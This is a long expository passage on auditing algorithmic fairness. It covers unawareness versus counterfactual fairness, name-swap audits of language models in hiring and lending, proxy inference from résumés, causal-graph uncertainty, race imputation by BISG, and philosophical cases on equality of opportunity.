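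The confusion does most harm when the audited model does not use the protected attribute. Changing the attribute cannot change such a model's output, so the model passes the attribute-flip test however heavily it relies on proxies. An auditor could then certify the insurer's unaware model as "counterfactually fair" despite its gap of 3. A model built with Kusner and colleagues' own method would probably fail the same audit, because that method uses the protected attribute to correct the other inputs. Auditors should therefore state which inputs they changed in the test and which they kept the same.

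*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) separates the two comparisons. Its baseline changes only the sensitive column, which the paper notes ignores causal effects on other columns. For the second comparison, a language model rewrites the record as it might have looked if the person had belonged to the other group, changing only inputs that group membership could plausibly affect. This is closer to the 2017 definition, but the result depends on the language model's implicit assumptions about cause and effect rather than on explicit equations.

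*FlipTest* (2019) changes the other inputs as well as the protected attribute. It uses optimal transport, which pairs members of one group with members of the other to minimize the total distance within pairs. The auditor then compares the model's predictions for the two people in each pair. Without a causal model, this gave nearly the same results on the law school data as Kusner and colleagues' causal model did. The results may not agree on other data because, as Silva argued about demographic parity, an auditor cannot tell from data on two groups what score a particular person would have had in the other group.

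### Name swaps in hiring and lending

Researchers have applied the audit-study design to language models on a large scale, with conflicting results. Gao and colleagues created 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real American job postings. Each pair differed only in the name. They instructed 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

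The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, accepted candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, with the largest gap in Llama 3.1 8B. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

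Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but their panel contains only one model from 2023, and they did not compare any model before and after such training.

The average gaps also understate how often a name changed the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of the total. It favoured the white-sounding name in 953 of these and the Black-sounding name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs that produces the 2.12-point gap. Among the later models, including those with no significant racial gap, the share of pairs with different answers ranged from 2.3% to 15%. A model that ignored names would give the same answer to both candidates in every pair. Some of the differences may come from reactions to particular names, or from randomness in the companies' services. Swapping one white-sounding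 name for another would show how often answers change for these reasons.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found much less in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests used 12 basic profiles for each of three areas (hiring, lending and emergency medical care), with names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four.

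None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Black-sounding names got ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap in callbacks was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that ruled out a gap much above 0.5 points. Several of the models Gao and colleagues tested had larger gaps than that, so the two audits' results differ, but the audits used different models and profiles. Vohra and Ravikiran's test was too imprecise to rule out small penalties in the lending and medical rankings.

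They were checking an earlier finding about charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. The reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or medical care. A candidate's place in the list seemed to matter more than race or gender. Being listed first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations on the ranking, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the difference was not significant.

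Another weakness of name-swap audits is that language models can usually recognize them. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models an obvious name-swap request and asked what it was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked otherwise identical applications as tied every time, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby, so a tie is weak evidence about how the models treat race. To get useful rankings, the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then mentioned a bias test without being asked only 2% of the time.

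In lending, the result can depend on which step the auditor tests. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a language model deciding mortgage applications approved applicants with typically Black and typically white names at the same rates for a given credit score. *MortarBench* (2026) examined an earlier step, the review of an applicant's bank statement. The researchers inserted a deposit from a named person or company and asked the models which deposits might come from abroad. On average, the models flagged non-English names 58.3 percentage points more often than English ones. The researchers' own mortgage agent reduced the gap to 33.1 points. An auditor who tested only the final approval could miss this difference, even if flagged applicants had to supply more paperwork.

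### Why deleting names is not enough

A résumé has no sex or ethnicity field for a developer to delete. Deleting the name removes one signal of both, but languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies can also reveal them. Research summarised in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how well AI models can infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, adding details associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. When languages were the only added detail, one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, identified ethnicity with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of about 0.97, compared with 0.13 when nothing was added.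 For gender, its score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 once the résumé also listed activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian details generally ranked highest, and those with Malay and Indian details lowest. When the models compared each version with the original résumé, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models to explain their choices raised the average to 7.2 points, though the effect varied by model. Some of the difference could reflect skills, since a robotics club might reasonably count in a candidate's favour. But in a separate check where only the stated language differed, and no job required a particular language, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested.

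Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether deleting languages as well would solve the problem. They gave all 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney the same line about languages and varied only the description of community work and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. The models were right every time when the cues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were subtle.

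In this experiment, however, the models made almost no use of what they could infer. Average scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao also found that the groups' ranking varied unpredictably between models, whereas Tan and colleagues found a fairly consistent ranking. The two teams used different models, countries and cues, so the disagreement may not have a single cause. Tan and colleagues' measure of shortlisting is also very sensitive, because it counts the résumés that get the top score for a job, and a single point can decide which ones do.

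The form of the question also affects the result. When Chen and Xiao forced the models to choose between two résumés, the selection rate for one group was 0.39 times that of the Anglo comparison group, which would look like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

For text, an auditor first has to decide what counts as the protected attribute and what counts as a proxy. A pronoun indicates a person's gender almost as directly as a column in a table, while membership of a women's football club is harder to classify. If the auditor counts only explicit statements, deleting them satisfies fairness through unawareness in a narrow sense, but the model can still infer the attribute and act on it. The practical alternative is to test how the model responds to one signal at a time.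 A name swap tests only names, which also suggest social class and foreignness, so even a clear response may not be a response to race.

### Using audit studies to test fairness methods

Audit studies of people can also help evaluate models. Ordinary hiring records show whom an employer chose, but not whom it would have chosen without discrimination. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment on age discrimination in hiring, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of older ones. The two groups had comparable résumés, so fair employers should have called them back at the same rate.

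Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers and tested a common remedy, which equalises callback rates in the training data. They randomly deleted older applicants without callbacks until the rates matched. To measure fairness, they subtracted older applicants' false positive rate from younger applicants'. A false positive is an applicant whom the model selects but who has no callback in the records. A positive difference means the model favours younger applicants.

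They also corrected the callbacks recorded in the data. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from the résumé and age. Then they changed only the age in each record and measured how much the prediction changed, which amounts to an attribute-flip test on a model of the employers. They removed callbacks from the young applicants who seemed to have benefited most from their age, and gave callbacks to the older applicants who seemed to have lost most, until both groups had the same callback rate.

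Equalising callback rates appeared to overcorrect when the results were measured against the original records. The random forest's difference in false positive rates was −0.031, which suggests a bias against the young. But measured against the corrected records, the difference still favoured the young, by 0.042 for the random forest and 0.095 for a neural network. Training on corrected records as well reduced the random forest's difference to 0.017. The original records had hidden the remaining discrimination because they counted employers' biased choices as correct.

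The general point is convincing, but the exact figures are less certain. Random assignment justifies equal callback rates for the two groups, but it does not show which individuals lost a callback because of their age. Individual corrections depend on predictions, and callbacks in these data are hard to predict. The uncorrected models' AUROC was only about 0.58 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Equalising rates can also create discrimination. Sariola reports that methods that equalised outcomes did so when the researchers made one group truly better qualified.

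### Testing models that never receive the attribute

An auditor learns nothing new about an unaware model from an attribute-flip test on tabular data, because the model's input has no column for the protected attribute. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) developed a three-step test for this case in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting*. It checks whether the changes that would win approval for a rejected applicant also make the applicant resemble another group.

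1. Train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the same inputs that the decision model uses.
2. For each rejected applicant, generate altered versions of the application that the decision model would approve, keeping the changes small.
3. Run the second model on the altered versions and count how many it assigns to a different group from the original.

In their example, a bank rejects a loan application from Anna, a researcher who has a good income but has had a permanent job for only two months. The auditor varies the length of her contract, her income and her regular spending until the bank's model approves the loan. The auditor counts a flip if the second model classifies Anna's real application as a woman's and the approved version as a man's. "Counterfactual" has yet another meaning here, because it refers to an altered application that the bank's model would approve,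 whether or not Anna would have had that application as a man.

Cornacchia and colleagues generated 100 altered versions of each rejected person's record. The table shows results from their companion paper, *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), for models that predict high incomes in the Adult census data without using sex. Some of the models also exclude every input whose correlation with sex or another sensitive attribute is at least 0.35.

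| Model | Women: share of altered versions classified as men | Men: share classified as women |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 80% | 9% |
| Boosted trees without correlated inputs | 84% | 7% |
| Support-vector machine | 81% | 8% |
| Support-vector machine without correlated inputs | 35% | 17% |
| Model trained with sex to reduce disparities, run without it | 43% | 35% |

For a support-vector machine, removing the correlated inputs greatly narrowed the difference between women and men. For boosted trees, it widened the difference slightly, perhaps because the remaining inputs together still revealed sex. The method can also help identify the inputs that reveal sex. In the reduced Adult data, increasing a person's working hours tended to make the second model classify them as male, while changing their job to clerical work had the opposite effect.

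A large difference between groups, which Cornacchia and colleagues treat as evidence of discrimination, can have other causes. About 68% of the people in the Adult data are men, so a classifier that predicts "male" more readily would produce some of the difference. The result also depends only on correlation. If men in the data work longer hours, any model that favours long hours will tend to make successful applications look more like men's. Under the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness, an auditor would also have to know whether sex influences working hours, and by how much. The method is more useful for finding proxies in an unaware model than for deciding whether the model is counterfactually fair.

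## Can an auditor establish that a system is counterfactually fair?

An auditor can often establish that a system does not use a protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened to the same people had they belonged to another group, which nobody can observe. An auditor can sometimes prove that a system fails this criterion, but concluding that it passes usually requires relying on a causal model that data cannot fully confirm.

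### The evidence for each criterion

To check unawareness, an auditor reads the list of inputs and the code that computes the score and applies the cut-off. The auditor does not need to know anyone's race or sex, or how the variables affect one another. Without the code, the auditor can run an attribute-flip test, which compares the system's outputs for pairs of records that differ only in the protected attribute. If the system always gives the same answer to the same record, a single pair with different outputs proves that it uses the attribute. Identical outputs are weaker evidence, since no one can try every possible record. But if the auditor tests 3,000 randomly drawn applicants this way and finds no difference, they can be 95% confident that the attribute would change the output for fewer than about one applicant in 1,000.

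To test counterfactual fairness, the auditor also needs each person's group, a causal model with equations, and an estimate of each person's background variables. The auditor uses these to generate the record each person would have had in the other group, then runs the system on the actual and generated records.

Nobody can compare a generated counterfactual record with a real one. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) calls evaluation "frustratingly difficult" for this reason, and notes that earlier studies generated both the original and the counterfactual people from a causal model that was hard to verify. Its own experiments measure individual fairness instead, which requires similar people to get similar predictions, so they don't test counterfactual fairness directly. In the red-car story, the counterfactually fair price differs by 6 points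 between two drivers with identical cars, so a counterfactually fair system may fail a test of individual fairness.

### Different equations can fit the same data

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations generally cannot be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

Suppose that U is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, and that applicants with A = 0 get a test score of S = 60 + 10U. For applicants with A = 1, consider two possibilities:

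- Parallel equations: S = 50 + 10U. U could be talent, which helps in any school.
- Reversed equations: S = 60 − 10U. U could be an independent streak, which good schools reward and bad schools punish.

Either way, half the applicants with A = 1 score 50 and half score 60. But the equations give different answers for what each of them would have scored in the other group.

| Actual score with A = 1 | Score with A = 0, parallel equations | Score with A = 0, reversed equations |
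|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 |

An experiment would not establish whether a system is counterfactually fair. If researchers could assign people to groups at random, they would find the same scores in the same proportions. Each person would still take the test in only one group, so no one would learn which pairs of scores belong to the same person.

Suppose the university requires 65 from applicants with A = 0 and 55 from those with A = 1. Under the parallel equations, this rule is counterfactually fair, because everyone it admits would have been admitted as a member of the other group. Under the reversed equations, every applicant would have received the opposite decision.

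Some systems fail whichever set of equations is correct. If the university requires 65 from everybody, it admits half the applicants with A = 0 and none of those with A = 1. Both sets of equations imply that half the applicants with A = 1 would have been admitted with A = 0, though they disagree about which half. If the groups have the same distribution of everything A does not influence, a difference between their distributions of predictions proves that a system is not counterfactually fair, as the dispute over demographic parity showed. Equal distributions of predictions do not prove that it is fair, as the rule with separate cut-offs shows.

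That condition is itself an assumption. Kusner and colleagues say that even when a causal model has passed the available tests, the parts those tests don't cover are conjecture, which new data may overturn.

### Requiring fairness under several causal models

Experts can also disagree about which variables influence which. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) imagine a university that chooses students for an honours programme by predicting who will graduate on time. The university believes that race affects whether students need a job, which affects how much they study. It cites national figures showing that 25% of full-time Asian-American students had jobs, compared with at least 35% of other students. Someone else might think that race also affects study time directly, or that a job makes graduation less likely even for students who study just as much.

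A cautious auditor might require counterfactual fairness under every plausible model, but this can rule out all useful decisions. In the entrance test, the university must treat a score of 60 with A = 1 like a score of 70 with A = 0 under the parallel equations. Under the reversed equations, it must treat a score of 60 the same in both groups. Together with the matching conditions for a score of 50, these requirements mean that every applicant must have the same chance of admission. Russell and colleagues note more generally that as the number of models grows, only constant predictors remain fair under all of them.

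They therefore propose (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness, which requires that each person's prediction would change by at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The probability reflects uncertainty about the person's background variables. With ε = 0.1, the university could give the higher scorers in each group a 55% chance of admission and the lower scorers a 45% chance. The counterfactual gap would be zero under the parallel equations and 0.1 under the reversed ones.

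To train such a system, a developer fits each causal model and uses it to generate counterfactual records. For each person and each model, the training objective then includes the penalty

max(0, |f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)| − ε),

where x′ is the person's counterfactual record. The penalty is zero if the prediction changes by no more than ε. A heavier weight on the penalties makes the system fairer but less accurate, so the developer looks for the smallest weight that meets the condition.

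An auditor can apply the same definition to an existing system by measuring the gap under each causal model and reporting the largest gap. The result is only as reliable as the list of models. A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, asked where such a list would come from, since people who do not know the true causal model often have only observational data.

### Uncertainty about the causal graph

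One answer is to generate the list of possible causal graphs from the data, as *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) does. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, too many to list by hand. A causal discovery algorithm searches for graphs that match the correlations in the data, but it often cannot determine the direction of an arrow. For example, B → C → D, B ← C ← D and B ← C → D all imply that B and D are unrelated among people with the same C.

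The auditor first states some constraints, such as that nothing else in the data influences age. The procedure then has three steps.

1. Resample the data many times, run the discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect every graph that fits its results.
2. For each graph, estimate the equations and generate a counterfactual record for each person.
3. Run the classifier on these records and count how many decisions change.

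Valério and colleagues summarise the changes with two switch rates, which Carreiro and colleagues proposed in 2023. The positive switch rate is the share of negative decisions that become positive in the counterfactual world, and the negative switch rate is the share of positive decisions that become negative. Because the rates count each direction separately, gains for some people cannot cancel out losses for others, as they can in a comparison of selection rates. But the rates miss any change in a person's score that leaves it on the same side of the cut-off.

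The first experiment used 1,000 simulated people with a binary protected attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers used only X₁ and X₂, so all of them satisfied fairness through unawareness. The table shows how often a boosted-tree classifier's negative decisions became positive when A changed from 0 to 1.

| Constraint on the graphs | Positive switch rate | 95% interval across graphs |
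|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| Neither X₁ nor X₂ influences A | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| A does not influence X₁ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |
| A does not influence X₂ | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |

The classifier and the test records are the same in every row. An auditor who assumes that X₁ and X₂ do not influence A would conclude that about 60% of the negative decisions depended on group membership, while one who assumes that A does not influence X₁ would find almost no effect. The data may fit both assumptions, because an arrow in either direction can explain a correlation between A and X₁ equally well. Common sense usually settles the direction for race or sex. It helps less with disability, which can lower people's income but can also result from the work that poor people do.

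Valério and colleagues then analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex did not influence one another and that nothing else in the data influenced any of the three. Depending on the classifier, 27% to 42% of white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black, and 28% to 39% of Black defendants predicted to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been white.

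For boosted trees, the 95% interval for white defendants ran from 0.288 to 0.288. This greatly understates the uncertainty, because the interval reflects only disagreement among the graphs the algorithm found, all of which had linear equations and no hidden common causes. The algorithm also assumes no selection bias, which is doubtful for records of people whom the police chose to arrest.

Valério and colleagues used the Adult census data to audit classifiers that left out sex. With no constraints on the causal graphs, they found little sign of discrimination, but the uncertainty was high. When they assumed that nothing else influenced sex, age, race or native country, they found unfairness against women with high confidence. The graphs differed more under this assumption. Normalised entropy, which is 0 if every graph has the same arrows and 1 if each arrow appears in half of them, rose from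 0.50 to 0.67. These differences evidently had little effect on the verdict.

### Hidden common causes

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) keep the causal graph fixed and ask how much a hidden common cause could compromise a predictor's fairness. In their law school example, race influences students' earlier grades and LSAT scores, and the grades influence the LSAT scores. The developer predicts first-year grades from the residuals of both, assuming that the residuals are unrelated. But rich parents might pay for tutoring that raises both the earlier grades and the LSAT scores. The developer would then misjudge the effect of grades on LSAT scores, and the supposedly fair predictor might still depend on race.

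Data cannot reveal the strength of such a cause, so the auditor tries a range of values. For each one, the auditor:

1. assumes that the residuals have a correlation of p and re-estimates the equations;
2. uses the new equations to generate the marks each student would have had if they had been of another race;
3. calculates residuals from these marks with the developer's original equations, and runs the predictor on them;
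4. averages the squared change in the students' predictions.

The result is zero if the original equations are right. With more than two inputs, a computer searches for the worst combination of correlations within a chosen limit. The auditor can also find the smallest correlation that would produce an unacceptable result, then ask experts whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues trace this reasoning to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

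In the law school data, unfairness jumped as the correlation moved away from zero, then changed little between 0.1 and 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect the jump came from a slight error in the model's form. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of British health service staff, where they predicted employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation.

In both datasets, the predictor built from residuals scored as less unfair than an unaware model at every level of correlation. But Kilbertus and colleagues scored the unaware model by how far its predictions were from the residual predictor's, not by how much they would change if a person's race were different. Two models can disagree for many reasons besides race, so this comparison is weaker than it sounds.

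### Bounds on what would have happened

An auditor can, without choosing equations, calculate the range of answers that the data allow. Suppose that 90% of applicants with A = 0 score 70 and 10% score 60, while half of those with A = 1 score 60 and half score 50. If the groups have the same distribution of background variables, then out of every 100 applicants with A = 1, 90 would have scored 70 in the other group and 10 would have scored 60. Fifty of the 100 actually scored 60, and at most 10 of them would have scored 60 in the other group too. So at least 40 of the 50, or 80%, would have scored 70.

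A university with a cut-off of 65 rejected all of these applicants, but at least 80% of them would have been admitted with A = 0. The auditor can therefore report that the system is not counterfactually fair without knowing the equations. In the earlier example, where half the applicants with A = 0 scored 70, the same reasoning puts the share who would have been admitted anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the auditor can't draw a conclusion from it.

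Researchers have developed bounds for more complicated systems. *PC-Fairness* (2019) treats counterfactual fairness as one case of a general measure that applies to individuals and to subgroups. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) gives a simple bound for systems that learn by trial and error which option to offer each person. The bound runs from the lowest to the highest expected result over all the values that A's descendants could have had, so it can be very wide if the result depends heavily on them. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds on direct and indirect effects when there may be hidden common causes.

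According to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), data usually cannot determine counterfactual probabilities even if the auditor knows the true causal graph, and bounds on them should widen as the auditor makes fewer assumptions. A conclusion that more people would accept because it assumes less is therefore likely to be less precise.

### When the auditor does not know people's groups

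All these methods use data on the protected attribute, which auditors often lack. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that auditors cannot directly apply measures such as the share of people whose decisions would change if demographic data are incomplete. Auditors commonly impute the attribute, which means they estimate it from other information. American regulators did this in car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, because lenders generally may not record applicants' race for loans other than mortgages.

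The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It multiplies the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group by the share of that group who live in a given place, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 of the state's Black residents and one in every 10,000 of its white residents. The products are in the ratio 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so someone there with that surname has a 67% chance of being Black. The method assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, which is false where relatives live near one another.

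Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had all reported their race, to average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and gender. They assigned each voter to the most likely racial group, which was correct for 81% of voters. However, the method classed 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the voters it classed as Black were white.

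When voters were grouped by reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. An audit that groups them by imputed race compares two groups that each include people of other races. If each voter's premium were the average for their reported race, the people classed as Black would pay $2.08 more than the average white voter, and those classed as white would pay $0.37 more than that average, because many of them are not white. The measured gap would shrink to $1.71.

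The gap with imputed race was $3.42, larger than the true gap. The imputation method relies on addresses, so it tends to assign people to the largest group in their area. It therefore partly measures where people live, which also affects premiums. After adjusting for age, gender and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with imputed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). For Asian voters, the unadjusted gap was smaller with imputed race ($1.77) than with reported race ($2.04).

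The premiums in this study vary only by zip code, age and gender, so they are probably more sensitive to errors about location than many other outcomes. But an auditor who lacks data on reported race cannot tell whether imputation has exaggerated a gap or hidden one. Xin and colleagues recommend treating results based on imputed race as diagnostic, and suggest that trusted third parties could hold demographic data and run the comparisons without revealing anyone's race to the insurer.

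Making a system fair towards imputed groups does not make it fair towards real ones. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove this for demographic parity with a counterexample. Two groups of equal size have scores between 0 and 1, spread evenly within these ranges:

| | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 80% | 0% | 20% |
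| Group Q | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The best guess is that everyone below 0.5 belongs to P and everyone above it to Q. A developer adds 0.3 to the scores below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from the others. Both imputed groups then have predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so parity holds exactly between them. But 40% of the real members of P are in the lower half of that range, compared with 60% of the real members of Q.

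Imputation can also reverse an individual's counterfactual. In the red-car story, where X = 2A + U and the insurer charges 1.5X − 1.5, a driver with A = 1 and X = 2 pays 1.5. With A = 0, this driver would have had X = 0 and a price of −1.5, which is 3 points lower. An auditor who wrongly imputes A = 0 will change A to 1, raise X to 4 and conclude that the price would have been 3 points higher. If the auditor also estimates the effect of race on car colour from imputed data that puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong category, the estimated effect falls from 2 to 1.2 and the average gap from 3 to 1.8.

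### What an audit report can claim

The table shows the strongest claims that each kind of access normally supports. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the auditor has | Unawareness | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A log of decisions, without people's groups | No firm claim | No claim |
| The ability to query the system | The output did or did not change in the pairs tested | No claim from attribute flips alone |
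| The input list and code | The system does or does not use the attribute | The system passes if A influences none of its inputs and it does not use A |
| Reliable data on people's groups | No further evidence needed | The system fails if predictions differ between groups whose background variables have the same distribution |
| A causal model | No further evidence needed | The system passes or fails if the model is correct |

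If a system uses inputs that the protected attribute A might influence, anyone who claims the system is counterfactually fair should name the causal graph, the people who chose it and the source of the data on group membership. They should also report the range of switch rates under other plausible graphs, and how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn the result.

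## When the verdicts conflict, which one tracks unfairness?

With a trusted causal model, an auditor could determine whether a system passes each criterion, but not which criterion to believe when they disagree. A car insurance premium based only on the car's colour passes unawareness and fails counterfactual fairness, and whether it wrongs anyone is a moral question. Three philosophers have approached such questions by matching each criterion with an older principle of equality and looking for cases where the criterion and the principle give different verdicts.

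### The principles behind the criteria

Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone may apply for a position, that the people in charge judge applications on merit, and that the best-qualified applicant gets it. Race and sex are rarely merits, though they might be when a director casts the part of Martin Luther King. A decision-maker who follows the principle therefore has a good reason to disregard them, and fairness through unawareness requires this by excluding them from the system's inputs.

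Formal equality covers the decision but not how people became qualified. Suppose a graduate school relies on a difficult test, and members of a disadvantaged minority do badly because they cannot afford coaching. Formal equality holds because anyone may apply and the best-prepared applicants get in, yet the arrangement still seems unfair. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that everybody had a sufficient chance to develop the qualifications. Counterfactual fairness seems to fit this principle because it compares applicants with the people they would have been if they had grown up in the other group.

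Luck egalitarianism is even more demanding than substantive equality of opportunity. On this view, it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. Nobody chooses their talents, so luck egalitarianism rejects inequalities that come from natural talent, which substantive equality of opportunity accepts. It does accept losses from gambles that people could have declined, which the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called bad option luck, but not losses from bad brute luck, such as being struck by lightning. Kusner and colleagues appeal to a similar idea when they describe race's effect on loan defaults as the result of a world that punishes people for something outside their control.

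A defender of unawareness can say that a decision-maker is responsible only for its own part. A judge who decides on the arguments presented in court acts fairly in one sense, even if poor defendants have worse lawyers, and a lender might likewise say that it isn't responsible for differences in applicants' schooling. The three philosophers doubt the comparison because courts belong to a long-standing practice that has good reasons for dividing up responsibility, while prediction systems do not. But university admissions and bank lending are also long-standing practices, so this reason for doubt is weaker when a prediction system takes over part of either.

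### Four cases

The philosophers' main cases produce every combination of verdicts except failure on both criteria. The last column gives their own judgement.

| Case | Unawareness | Counterfactual fairness | Does it seem fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind admissions system trained on biased records | Passes | Fails, if race influences the inputs that reveal it | No |
| Aptitude test adjusted for a group it underrates | Fails | Passes, if the adjustment is exact | Yes |
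| Internship that requires fluent Spanish | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Law school that selects by a pre-law course | Passes | Passes | No |

In the first case, a graduate programme screens applicants with a system that does not receive their race. The training records were heavily biased against a small minority, and the other inputs together reveal who belongs to it. The system discards applications from some members of this minority because of their group, though nobody who built or runs it knows this. These applicants do no better than if the school had barred them from applying, so the school does not give them formal equality of opportunity.

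A defender of unawareness can argue that the unfairness comes from the records. The system would also reject an applicant from outside the minority who had the same file, and formal equality always required a sound measure of merit as well as a ban on using race. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes that an auditor who finds a system unaware still has to check whether it judges people on merit.

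The second case involves an employer whose aptitude test gives members of a minority lower scores than they deserve, because the testing conditions put them under extra pressure. The philosophers stipulate this effect and do not claim that real tests work this way. The employer adds points to the group's scores to compensate. If the correction is right, everyone competes on ability, as when a university ranks applicants by S + 10A in the entrance test example. The employer then satisfies formal equality by taking group membership into account, even though the rule against doing so was supposed to express formal equality.

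The best reply is that a correction applied to a whole group is rarely right for its individual members. Suppose the pressure lowers the scores of half the members by 20 points and does not affect the rest. The employer cannot tell who was affected, so it adds 10 points to every member's score. The cut-off is 65.

- A member with an ability of 80 who lost 20 points rises from 60 to 70 and gets the job, as they should.
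- A member with an ability of 70 who lost 20 points rises from 50 to 60 and still misses out.
- A member with an ability of 60 who lost nothing rises from 60 to 70 and gets the job, while an outsider with the same ability does not.

The outsider has a legitimate complaint. A defender of unawareness would change the testing conditions instead, which requires no data on anyone's group. That is the better remedy where it is possible, but a lender or university cannot change the schooling an applicant has already had.

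In another example, an employer uses a Spanish exam to select interns for a role that requires fluent English and Spanish. Every applicant had to take a language class at school and could have chosen Spanish. Many Hispanic applicants also speak it at home. The exam fails counterfactual fairness, because a Hispanic applicant who took another language and passed the exam might have failed it if they had not been Hispanic. But everyone had the chance to learn Spanish and the role requires it, so the exam satisfies substantive equality of opportunity. The philosophers think luck egalitarians should accept it too, because students who chose another language are responsible for that choice.

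That last step is hasty. A student who speaks Spanish at home can use the class to learn French and finish knowing both languages. A student from an English-speaking home has to give up French to learn Spanish, and nobody chooses their parents' language. Counterfactual fairness is sensitive to this inequality, which the philosophers overlook in their verdict. Still, the inequality seems a poor reason to stop an employer from testing for a skill the work requires.

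In the fourth case, a law school bases admission mainly on whether applicants took a pre-law course. Its applicants come from two local colleges with the same racial and gender mix. One college began offering the course after these students had enrolled, and the other never did. Race and sex have no effect on who took the course, so the rule passes both criteria. But students at the second college had no chance to take it and could not have foreseen this when they chose where to study.

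Kusner and colleagues could answer that they take the list of protected attributes as given, and that we should not expect a test for racial discrimination to find unfairness unrelated to race. An auditor could add the applicant's college to the list, and the rule would then fail. But an auditor who added everything people cannot control would have to include talent. Admitting people by talent, the counterfactually fair solution to the entrance test, would then fail too.

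Even a list that long would not make counterfactual fairness match luck egalitarianism. The philosophers imagine a bank that insures business loans according to the predicted quality of each owner's next decisions. It insures Frank, who has a history of reckless decisions but is not about to make another, and turns down Rita, who has a history of careful decisions but is about to make a rare mistake. Then Rita's mistake ruins her business and a meteorite destroys Frank's. The bank satisfies counterfactual fairness because it considered only people's choices. But Rita ends up worse off than Frank despite having been far more responsible, which most luck egalitarians would consider unfair because they judge people by their whole record.

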